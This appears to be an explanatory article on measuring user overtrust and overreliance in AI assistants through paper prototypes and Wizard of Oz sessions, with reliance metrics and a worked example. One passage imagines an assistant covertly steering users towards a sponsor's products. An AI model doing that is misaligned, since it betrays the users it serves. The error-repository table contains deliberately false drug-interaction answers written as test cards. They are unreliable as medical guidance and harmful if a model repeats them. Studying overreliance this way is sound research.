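# Testing user trust in an AI assistant with facilitator-staged paper prototypes: what the method can and cannot reveal about overtrust

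## Paper prototypes, staged AI answers and overtrust

A paper prototype is a mock-up of an interface on paper or cards, with a person supplying its responses by hand. Design teams use them to try out software before anyone writes code. They can try out an AI assistant in the same way. The participant asks a question, and the facilitator running the session hands over the answer the assistant is supposed to give. A team may want to learn from this whether people would believe the assistant when it is wrong.

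Suppose a participant in such a session asks whether she may take two medicines together. The facilitator lays down a card with the words "Yes, these are safe to take together." The answer is wrong, because the team picked a pair that pharmacists warn against. The participant reads the card, nods and goes on to the next task.

This participant accepted a single confident sentence with no source or warning, and nothing in the layout prompted her to check it. If most of the next participants do the same, the team has grounds to change the design. But she may have already believed the two medicines were safe, in which case the card did not change her mind. She may also have trusted the facilitator more than the imaginary assistant, and she did not actually have to take the pills. Because a team member wrote the mistake, the session cannot show how often the finished assistant would make a similar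 one or whether it would sound as confident.

### What paper prototyping was made for

Designers took up paper prototyping in the mid-1980s, and it spread in the 1990s through companies such as IBM, Honeywell and Microsoft. The usability consultant Snyder (2001) describes the usual procedure in *Paper prototyping*. The team picks realistic tasks and sketches every window, menu and message they require. One or two developers then play the "computer". The user clicks by touching a drawn button and types by writing in a drawn field, and the developers swap the pieces of paper in response. They do not explain the interface, because the team wants to see where users get lost without help.

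The method quickly finds usability problems such as terms that users misread, steps in an order they don't expect, missing information, and functions nobody wants. Snyder allows a day or two to build a prototype from existing screen shots and up to a week for a new design, and describes one team that redrew an entire shopping site in an evening after two bad tests. Snyder knew of only one published study on whether the problems found this way are the real ones. In it, three researchers at GTE Labs compared a paper prototype with a working one and found largely the same problems in both. The working version revealed a few more but took weeks to build instead of days.

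That result concerns ordinary software and should be applied to AI assistants with care. Snyder warns that paper prototypes "don't demonstrate technical capability" and advises teams to include somebody who knows the technical constraints. This is enough for a print menu, because the developer who plays the computer can follow the same rules the program will follow. Nobody on the team can look up what the model will answer to the question about the two medicines, because no such rules exist for it.

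### The Wizard of Oz study

Conversation is hard to sketch as a set of screens, so researchers on language interfaces instead used Wizard of Oz studies, in which a person secretly controls a system that participants believe is automatic. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace the idea to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk and to IBM's "listening typewriter" of 1983, a simulated dictation machine. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name around 1980, during doctoral work at Johns Hopkins University, and sitting behind an actual curtain.

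*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes six steps for developing a calendar program that accepted typed English. After interviewing 23 professionals about their appointment books and writing the database functions, Kelley ran a first round of sessions with no language software, supplying every response by hand. Kelley then used the sentences people had typed to build a first language processor. Fifteen more participants used the program while Kelley, in another room, stepped in whenever it failed, enlarged its dictionaries after each session and gradually withdrew. These participants knew that an experimenter next door was monitoring the printout, but not that the experimenter was answering. In the last step, six new participants used the program with no human help, and it responded correctly to between 86 and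 97 percent of their requests, depending on how strictly one counts.

Kelley stepped in to repair the program's mistakes. A team studying overtrust has to introduce mistakes, and the older literature records less experience of doing that. In or before 2013, Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and researchers with experience of the method. Nine complained of delays caused by the operator (the person who plays the assistant, often called the "wizard"), seven mentioned the difficulty of keeping that person hidden, and only two brought up simulating errors.

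A test that stays on paper also lacks the final step of the calendar study, in which the program ran alone. In that step, the program stored three wrong appointments because one participant typed "630" where others typed "6:30". Kelley thought any human would have understood the entry, so an operator playing the program would probably never have made that mistake.

The method remains in use. Smashing Magazine's *Unmasking The Magic* (2025) recommends it to designers of agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In *On LLM Wizards* (2024), Fang, Bravo and colleagues replaced the hidden human operator with GPT-4, then a leading language model.

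### Three arrangements for a session

A staged answer is one that a person wrote, chose or improvised and presented as the assistant's. Teams can stage answers using a visible person, a hidden operator or a fixed script.

With a visible person, the session resembles the tests in Snyder's 2003 book *Paper Prototyping*. The book names four roles: the user, the facilitator, the "Computer" and the observer, although in a small team the facilitator often plays the computer as well. The participant can see somebody choosing the card about the two medicines. This setup costs almost nothing, and if she asks something unexpected, that person can write a new card on the spot. But seeing a person provide every answer may change how much she believes it.

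A hidden operator reads the question on a screen elsewhere and sends back a reply that looks automatic, so the participant responds to what she takes for a machine. This usually involves deceiving her and explaining afterwards, though Kelley notes that in some studies participants know about the operator from the start. The operator has to be quick and, above all, consistent. An operator who words the medicine answer firmly for one participant and cautiously for the next has unintentionally run two different tests.

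With a fixed script, the team writes every answer in advance, so each participant who asks about the two medicines gets the same sentence. MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation*, a set of course notes, would class this as low fidelity in depth because the prototype has canned responses and no working function behind them. The script makes sessions comparable, but the team has no card for an unexpected question such as "What if I take them six hours apart?" A script can also limit what a visible person or a hidden operator may answer, and a team that wants to compare participants will probably need one in either case.

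If a live model is available, the team could let it generate answers during the test instead of staging them. Whether staging is still useful then depends on what the team wants to find out.

### Trust and reliance

"She trusted it" can describe what the participant felt or what she did, but research on automation separates the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the assistant's answer. Circumstances also affect whether a person relies on that answer. The participant might trust the card but still ring a pharmacist because calling is easy, or doubt it but take both medicines because the pharmacy is shut and her head hurts. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible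 AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, or to see what it can do.

Her nod in the test session is therefore at most a weak sign of reliance, because trust by definition requires having something to lose, and she has very little to lose when no one will take the medicines.

Overtrust is more trust than the assistant's reliability warrants. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*, and they distinguish it from *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. A participant whose trust is specific might believe the assistant about a pharmacy's opening hours but double-check what it tells her about drug interactions. Identifying overtrust means comparing what the user expects with what the assistant can do, and a paper prototype doesn't show what the assistant can do. If two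 of the ten answer cards are wrong, the "assistant" is 80 percent reliable only because somebody wrote two wrong cards. The team can measure how much participants trust the prototype, but it cannot call that trust excessive until it knows how the product performs.

Overreliance means acting on a wrong answer, and researchers usually detect overtrust by looking for it. In the example, the participant overrelies if she takes the two medicines because of the card. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include handing over decisions that people ought to keep. They also point out that a simple count of accepted answers includes both people the system persuaded and people who already agreed with it.

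The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of a right answer. The participant might go without a medicine that she could safely have taken. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check what conversational agents tell them, warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. Appropriate reliance avoids both: the user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that also requires her to be able to tell them apart. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will usually end up with the right answer, but she is only complying. A session with a single wrong card therefore cannot show appropriate reliance, because the team also has to see what she does with right answers.

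These choices depend on the participant's mental model, her working idea of what the assistant can do, how it does it and when it fails. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes in the term the user's sense of where the system's errors begin and end. Norman (1983), in *Mental Models*, found such models incomplete and unstable, and held that they need not be accurate as long as they work well enough for the person to get a result. Accepting the card is quite reasonable if the participant thinks the assistant looks up each pair of medicines in an official database, but it looks careless or hurried if she thinks the assistant composes plausible sentences. Each case calls for a different remedy, so a team has to find out what she believed as well as what she did.

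### Trust in the assistant and trust in its maker

So far, this section has discussed trust in the assistant's competence, but users can also trust the aims of whoever made it. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developers, and that they expect both competence and alignment, by which the paper means a fit with the user's values and interests. The participant with the two medicines expects the assistant to know about drug interactions. Because it is giving medical advice, she may also expect it to care about her health as a doctor has a duty to. And she may assume that the company behind it tested the answers properly and has no stake in which medicine she buys.

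That last assumption can fail even when every answer is correct. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who treats an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. A medicines assistant that steered people towards a sponsor's painkiller would be similar. The participant's trust would be misplaced even though every card was correct, and a test that only counts how often participants accept wrong answers would miss it.

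Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because trusting someone means counting on their motives or commitments, and a machine has none. Manzini and colleagues answer that users often experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know it is with a machine, that this leaves them open to harm, and that people can trust a machine indirectly by trusting its makers. The dispute matters little for running a test, as long as the questions to participants separate whether the assistant knows the answer from whose interests it serves.

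Teams can explore the second question on paper. In the interview *Streamlining the Design Process with Paper Prototyping*, Snyder recounts a test of the travel site Priceline before its launch. The site, then unknown, asked people to name a destination and a price and give a credit card number before seeing any flights. The paper sessions showed the team what would help people believe that the site was legitimate. However, those participants had an actual business proposal to judge, which a plain card with no company name doesn't provide.

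### Why test before release

In 2024, Manzini and colleagues still described assistants that act for users across many domains as a future development. As of late 2026, such assistants are on sale, and they browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. An assistant like that could act on the wrong answer about the two medicines and order both before the user has read anything.

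Microsoft acknowledges the risk in a note on its 365 Copilot assistant, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. The note lists financial, psychological and physical harm among the possible results of overreliance and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes overreliance as a problem that grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse once institutions have built it in. If so, waiting for complaints after launch is a poor way to find it. There is less evidence of actual harm than these warnings suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known cases are often isolated, which they attribute partly to the lack of good measures. They do not expect better models to remove overreliance, because the remaining errors become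 harder to notice.

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance into those in the user, such as limited time or expertise, those in the design around the model, such as explanations and points of friction, and those in the model, such as flattery and a confident tone. A paper session has a real user and a rough version of the real design, but no model. A card can imitate a confident tone, but a person decided where to use that tone and what to get wrong. Google's *Simulating Intelligence*, a guide for product designers, likewise lets people stand in for the model in early prototypes and leaves the model's typical errors to later prototypes built with something close to the final technology. Google tested one image-recognition demo this way, and it reported a bobsled in a meeting room, a mistake few people would think to write on a card. Which parts of overtrust can a team find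 on paper, and which depend on the model's behaviour?

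## Choosing what to measure in a session

Overtrust is an attitude, so a facilitator cannot observe it directly. The facilitator can see a participant read a card, write down a decision or reach for the leaflet in the medicine box, and the team has to decide before the session which of these events will count as evidence. Researchers mostly choose from four measures: ratings on a trust questionnaire, agreement with the assistant, switching to the assistant's answer after giving a different one, and checking the answer against something else. The same session can look alarming on one measure and fairly harmless on another.

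### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, the participant rates statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", usually on a scale of five or seven points. It takes a minute, works with any prototype and doesn't require the team to stage a mistake. It is also the only one of the four measures in which participants say directly how much they trust the AI. But the ratings often don't predict what people do, so a team can't rely on them to learn whether users will act on wrong answers.

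Choosing a design by its trust score can mean choosing the one in which users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 65 people judged from photographs whether meals were above a given fat content. A simulated AI gave them advice, some of it deliberately wrong. For half the meals, the advice came with a list of ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and for the other half, with four photographs of similar meals. Participants rated their trust in the version with ingredient lists at 3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 for the version with photographs. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the lists and 63 percent with the photographs. When the advice was right, they did about equally well with both.

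In a companion experiment, other participants predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meals themselves, and they trusted the version with photographs more. The participant in a paper session should therefore decide what to do about the two medicines, because guessing the assistant's answer is a different task and may favour a different design.

In their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected ratings of some kind. They too argue that trust scores do not indicate appropriate reliance, because a person may give a high score to a system that merely agrees with her, or depend on a system she distrusts. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and did the reverse with human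 experts. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence behind a language model's claims lowered participants' trust in the model without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

Trust scores are still somewhat related to behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a rating after every problem instead of once at the end. Doctors in that study accepted 26 percent of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

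Those figures suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. Doctors with high trust followed more of the advice, whether it was good or bad, so their ratings predicted how much advice they would follow but not how well they would tell good advice from bad. The doctors also learned after each problem whether the AI had been correct. Participants in a paper session usually get no such feedback, so their ratings depend on how the cards look and perhaps on how much they like the facilitator. Ratings are worth collecting, preferably several times in a session, to compare with behaviour, but they cannot replace a record of what people did.

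### Agreement with the assistant

The simplest behavioural measure is a count of how often the participant's decision matches the assistant's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the general version, the agreement fraction, which is the number of decisions that match the system divided by the total number of decisions. On its own, this number is nearly useless for studying overtrust. If the assistant is wrong on 3 of 12 cards, a pharmacist who ignores it and answers everything correctly will still agree with it on the other 9.

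The count becomes more informative once the team separates wrong cards from right ones:

Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

Researchers need to define "accepted" before the session starts. The participant's nod in the example of the two medicines should not count. A decision written on a slip of paper, such as "take both now" or "take only the first", is better because two observers will code it the same way.

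The overreliance rate still cannot distinguish people the assistant persuaded from people who already agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this the major disadvantage of counting agreement and add that the difference matters ethically as well as statistically.

One remedy is to give the same tasks to a second group that never sees the assistant. Buçinca and two other researchers did this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which asked participants to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. On the questions the simulated AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation found it 8 percent of the time, so the wrong suggestions evidently misled many people who would have answered correctly alone. In *Beyond AI advice*,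 Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across ten datasets, most of them on medical diagnosis, online reviews and misinformation. They estimated that wrong advice lowered accuracy by an average of only about 5 percentage points. The size of the effect clearly depends on the task and the advice.

A comparison group leaves the main group's session undisturbed, but it takes more participants and shows only an average effect. The team learns that the card about the two medicines raised the number of wrong decisions, but not which participants it swayed, so the team cannot ask them why.

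### Switching after a first answer

The team can find out whom the advice swayed by asking each participant for her own answer before showing her the card. She reads the question about the two medicines, marks a decision on a slip and hands it over. The facilitator then lays down the assistant's answer, and she marks a final decision on a second slip. The procedure comes from older research on how people use human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and makes the final choice. It is now the norm. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first answer and only 4 showed the advice from the start, with some doing both. Seven of the 22 used simulated AI, so staged advice is accepted in this research, although Raees and Papangelis warn that it may not reproduce how people behave with a real system.

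The most basic measure based on the participant's first answer is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the assistant's answer. It measures how much the assistant influences participants, but a high value could be good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues split it into two ratios according to who was right.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

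Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and only a participant who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. A participant who always adopts the assistant's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

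Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants followed correct advice 30 percent of the time when their first answer was wrong, and kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 72 percent of the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the first figure to 39 percent and left the second roughly unchanged. Average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

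Berger and colleagues found the same pattern. People took right advice that contradicted them 34 percent of the time and resisted wrong advice 80 percent of the time. In both studies, people tended to keep their own answers whether or not they should have. A team that stages only wrong cards might see the 80 percent and mistake what is mostly stubbornness for good judgment.

These measures suit tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely tested them on the open-ended text that a language model writes. For answers that are numbers, Ibrahim and colleagues describe an alternative called weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the assistant:

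Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A participant who guesses that a dose lasts four hours, reads "eight hours" on the card and settles on six has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The team has to decide how much movement counts as reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Participants relied on the advice in 80 percent of trials if any real movement counted, 61 percent if only movement of more than halfway counted, and 33 percent if only movement almost all the way to the advised number counted.

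### A worked example

Suppose eight participants each do 12 tasks with the medicines assistant, choosing one of four actions each time. Three of the 12 cards give wrong advice, so participants make 24 decisions in total in response to wrong advice. The team records an initial answer for every task.

| First answer | Decisions | Ended on the wrong advice | Ended on another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
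| Right | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 13 |

The overreliance rate is 11 ÷ 24, or 46 percent. But participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 6 of the 16 cases where their first answer was right, or 38 percent. The other ten decisions in that row stayed right, so RSR is 10 ÷ 16, or 62 percent after rounding down.

The gap comes from the five decisions in the second row, where the participant was already wrong before seeing the card. In some she may have already made the same mistake as the assistant, and in others she may have switched from one wrong answer to another. All five count toward the 46 percent because the final answer followed the assistant's wrong advice, but no participant gave up a right answer in any of them.

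The overreliance rate therefore depends on how hard the tasks are. If the team had picked harder questions, only 8 of the 24 first answers might have been right. With participants otherwise behaving as before, they would switch to the wrong advice in three of those eight cases and end on it in ten of the other sixteen. The overreliance rate would rise to 13 ÷ 24, or 54 percent, even though participants would be no more likely to abandon a right answer. A difference between two teams' overreliance rates may reflect only a difference in their questions.

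Both the 38 percent and the 46 percent are worth reporting. The 38 percent leaves out the participant who already believed the two medicines were safe, because Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the advice confirms the first answer. They reason that nobody can tell whether she relied on the assistant or on herself. But without the card she might have felt unsure enough to ring a pharmacist. The 46 percent is the relevant figure for how many people would leave with a dangerous answer, and the 38 percent for how often the assistant talks people out of a safe one.

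Published ratios with the same name do not always use the same denominator. Bo and colleagues also count cases in which the participant's first answer and the assistant's advice were both wrong but different. Suppose that two of the eight wrong first answers in the table matched the assistant's and did not change, while three of the other six changed to match it. Under this rule, participants overrelied in 9 of 22 cases, or 41 percent. A report on a session should therefore give the raw counts, so that readers can work out any of the three percentages.

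RAIR is calculated from the 72 decisions made with right advice, which the table leaves out. If the first answer was wrong in 20 of them and the participant switched to the right advice in 9, RAIR is 45 percent. Participants would have failed to switch to the right advice in more than half of those cases, and making the assistant's tone less confident to reduce overreliance could lower RAIR further. All these percentages are rough because there are so few decisions. One changed decision would move the 38 percent by about six points.

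### How asking first changes the result

Asking for a first answer makes the participant think about the question before the assistant can influence her, which may reduce the overreliance the team wants to measure. *To Trust or to Think* tested this as one of three designs meant to reduce overreliance. The other two made people click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, the three designs cut acceptance of wrong suggestions about the main source of carbohydrates from 64 to 48 percent. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, the drop from 30 to 26 percent was not statistically significant. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not establish how much of the effect came from asking first.

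Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the order directly in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings at once agreed with 71 percent of the abnormalities it flagged, while those who recorded their own findings first agreed with 65 percent. Recording a first answer helped a little when the AI was wrong, hurt a little when it was right, and took no extra time on average. These differences are small and, with 19 people, uncertain, but they are in the same direction as those in the larger experiment.

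The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5 percent of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. This may partly reflect justified confidence in their expertise, but people also dislike reversing a decision they have put on record. A participant who has just handed her answer to a facilitator may be even more reluctant to change it, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

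Bo and colleagues defend asking for a first answer before showing the advice. Their participants were paid online workers with no stake in the questions. The researchers argue that such people have little reason to engage with the task, so showing them the advice immediately produces artificially high overreliance, and that a first answer restores some of the involvement a real user would bring. The argument is convincing for a student who has attempted a problem before turning to a chatbot, but weaker for someone with a headache who asks the medicines assistant because she has no answer of her own.

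The choice should therefore depend on how people will use the product. If the team isn't sure, it can show half the participants the card at once and ask the other half to answer first. The first half gives an acceptance rate closer to ordinary use, and the second half shows whether people who accepted the card's answer already agreed with it or switched to it. If there are too few participants to split, each can do some tasks without answering first and then some with a first answer. This order is safer than the reverse because people who get used to answering first may keep doing so silently.

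Thinking aloud, a standard request in usability tests, may have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their meal experiment with 11 people who talked through their decisions. Most of them preferred the photographs, as participants in the prediction task had, whereas participants who made their decisions silently had not. The researchers suspect that talking made people analyse the advice more carefully. Questions about what the participant believes need their own methods and are better asked after she has written down her decision.

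### Checking behaviour

A participant who doubts the card can ask where the answer came from, read the leaflet or look the medicines up. An observer can record each of these actions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (noticing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Studies tend to treat these three as one. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly.

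Counting how often participants check the assistant's answers helps designers decide what to fix. One participant might never doubt the card about the two medicines. Another might open the leaflet, fail to find the section on interactions and take both anyway. Both count equally toward the overreliance rate, but only the second would benefit from a clearer link to the evidence. Counting checks also reveals effort that can't be seen in final answers. For example, a participant might look up every right answer and find the assistant too slow to be worth using.

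To observe any of this on paper, the team has to provide something to check. It can put the real leaflets on the table, prepare source cards to hand over on request, and let the participant use her phone. The facilitator should mention these once at the start and not point to them afterwards. A leaflet within reach is easier to consult than one in a bathroom cabinet, and a participant who knows she is being watched may be more diligent than she is at home, so the rate of checking in a session is probably an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use.

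When a participant doesn't check an answer, it is hard to know why. They may have known the answer already, or may plan to ask a pharmacist later. Logs of real conversations have the same limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users say next but leave beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. In a paper prototype session, the team can at least ask for a final decision and include "ask a pharmacist" among the options.

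Observers should also record asking for a source separately from reading it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier work in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly, so a participant may ask for a source card, see that one exists and look no further. Observers should record reading an explanation separately too, because the explanation comes from the same assistant and so does not check the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more.

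## Writing the assistant's answers and mistakes

A team can calculate an overreliance rate, RAIR or RSR only if it knows beforehand which cards are right and which are wrong. The wrong cards are harder to write because people imitating a machine tend to make mistakes that seem sensible to people. Much of the preparation therefore consists of deciding in advance what someone would otherwise improvise during the session.

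### Tasks and right answers

The team begins by choosing questions whose answers can be checked. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is suitable because the answer is in the leaflet for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two pharmacists could reasonably disagree about "What is the best painkiller for me?", so the team couldn't tell whether a participant who accepted the answer on the card had overrelied on it.

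The questions also have to be hard enough that people need help. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, researchers wrote 32 yes-or-no questions from two children's books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people working without an AI, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried 30 questions on 90 students. The share who answered correctly ranged from 19 percent on the hardest question to 88 percent on the easiest.

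Keeping only the questions that people get wrong can make participants agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. In the experiment with 308 people, participants who saw a bare answer agreed with the wrong ones 78 percent of the time and with the right ones 67 percent. The researchers attributed this to having chosen questions on which most people's hunch is wrong, which makes the wrong answer sound more plausible. A deck for the medicines assistant should therefore mix questions that most people can answer alone with ones they can't. Ten colleagues from outside the team can roughly check the mix in an afternoon.

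Next, the team writes the right answers and asks a pharmacist to confirm them. Right and wrong cards need to have the same length and layout, or participants may tell them apart by appearance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* achieved this by using one prompt for both. The researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was, and limited the reply to one paragraph of 180 words. Without the limit, replies had ranged from 48 to 213 words.

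### The error repository

An error repository is a table prepared in advance that lists several kinds of wrong answer for each right one. Jansen and Colombo introduced it in *Wizard of Errors* (2022) for systems that recognise objects in images, and they included four kinds of error. In a segmentation error, the system identifies the wrong part of the picture, such as a face in the background. In a similarity error, it confuses related things, such as sugar and salt. In a wild error, its answer has no apparent connection to the right one, such as a carrot for sugar. In a no-recognition error, it gives no answer. Their row for oats lists cinnamon, flour, carrots and a blank.

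These kinds of error suit one-word labels, but an assistant's answer runs to several sentences and can go wrong halfway through. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of mistake in a model's written reasoning about moral situations: omitting an important point, contradiction, and hallucination (an invented detail). Adding the similarity error as a "mix-up" gives four columns for the medicines assistant. Only the second column below is safe to follow.

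| Question | Right answer | Omission | Contradiction | Invention | Mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | No. Together they make serious bleeding more likely. | Ibuprofen works well for headaches. Take it with food. | Yes, you can. People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen because of bleeding. | Yes. A 2021 trial found the pair safe for up to a week. | Yes. Paracetamol is the usual painkiller for people on warfarin. |
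| Can I take paracetamol tablets with a cold-and-flu powder? | Not if the powder contains paracetamol, as many do. You could take too much. | The tablets help with aches and the powder with a blocked nose. | Yes, take both. Many powders contain paracetamol, and you should never double the dose. | Yes. The body absorbs powders too slowly for the doses to add up. | Yes. Most adults can take ibuprofen with a paracetamol powder. |
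| Can I drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin? | No. The juice raises the level of the drug in your blood. | Take simvastatin once a day, in the evening. | Yes, a glass is fine. Grapefruit juice can push simvastatin to a harmful level. | Yes. Newer tablets have a coating that blocks the juice's effect. | Yes. Orange juice doesn't affect simvastatin. |
| Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol? | Yes, most adults can. Keep to the dose on each packet. | Yes. Take both whenever the pain comes back. | No, never combine them. They work differently, so most adults can take both. | No. Together they form a compound that harms the liver. | No. Ibuprofen and aspirin both irritate the stomach. |

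The last row is included because its right answer is "yes". If the answer were "no" on every right card and "yes" on every wrong one, an attentive participant could learn the pattern. The facilitator can also use the second column to tell participants afterwards which cards were wrong, which is important when the subject is medicine.

A team that used only one kind of error could get a misleading result, because people notice some kinds far more often than others. When Park and colleagues asked 800 people whether a piece of reasoning contained an error, 69 percent spotted a contradiction and 66 percent a hallucination, but only 39 percent an omission. About 16 percent reported an error where there was none. The same participants would therefore look more vigilant with a deck full of contradictions than with one full of omissions. Nobody asks the participant in a medicines session whether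 the card contains an error, so she may well notice fewer errors than these figures suggest.

There is no standard list of error types. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the categories used by benchmarks for hallucination detectors, programs that look for false statements in a model's output. Conflicts with a source and unsupported additions recur under different names, but the categories don't match exactly. The team can choose the types of error that would do the most harm in its own product.

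Before the cards go into a deck, someone who hasn't seen the table should read each one and write down what is wrong with it. Park and colleagues had two people do this, and even with standard editing rules, about 3 percent of their texts contained a second, unintended error. Some wrong answers are also too hard to write convincingly. Jones and colleagues found that advisors assigned to argue for a false position sometimes could not do so coherently. If the team cannot word a wrong card believably, it should drop the question.

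### When a person picks the errors

Once the table is ready, the team could let the facilitator decide during the session when and how the assistant should be wrong. Few researchers have tried this. Jansen and Colombo cite a 2012 review in which only 3.7 percent of Wizard of Oz studies with robots included deliberate errors. Their own study is one of the few to look at how people choose those errors.

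Ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in at least one project, acted as an image recogniser built into a smart kitchen counter. Each watched a video in which somebody added 12 ingredients to bowls, one at a time. The video paused after each ingredient, and the student marked what it was, chose a confidence score, and then sent either the right label or one of the four wrong ones in the repository. Every student did this twice, aiming for 50 percent accuracy the first time and 70 percent the second. The screen showed the accuracy so far, so that the student could adjust.

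The students came close to both targets, averaging 59 and 69 percent. With 12 ingredients, 59 percent means about seven right answers instead of six, and the students hesitated to make errors at first. The score on the screen made the targets easy to reach, but the errors the students chose were much less like a machine's. They mostly sent similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones. One student found it strange to report that the machine had recognised nothing when the ingredient was clearly visible.

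The students also based the recogniser's mistakes on their own ignorance. They mislabelled coconut oil in 85 percent of its appearances, compared with an average of 32 percent for the other ingredients, and one explained that they had never used it. They thought eggs and carrots would be easy for a machine to recognise because of their distinctive shapes, but overlooked how many forms both can take. They also gave wrong labels lower confidence scores than right ones, although a real recogniser can score wrong labels just as highly.

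Jansen and Colombo call these results preliminary. All ten students came from one faculty and picked labels from a list instead of writing answers. No end users took part, so the study can't show whether a wild error damages trust more than an understandable one. No trained recogniser labelled the same video either, so the contrast with a machine rests on general knowledge of how such systems behave. The coconut oil result is still striking, and something similar could easily happen with medicines. A facilitator who takes ibuprofen every week might have the assistant answer correctly about ibuprofen but wrongly about drugs with unfamiliar names.

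### Imitating a system that writes

An operator who writes whole sentences has even more opportunity to show common sense. Yang, Cranshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Sketching NLP*, faced this problem while designing a writing assistant for a word processor. They wanted to show users realistic mistakes without spending months on a working system, and nine researchers in language technology helped them look for a way. An unrestricted Wizard of Oz study was unsuitable because the language software of the time often failed for lack of common sense, and operators can't help using theirs. Hand-written rules and the ready-made models then available to the public were far cruder than the systems the team wanted to imitate. When the team built a simple model, its sentences were so awkward that the awkwardness obscured everything else.

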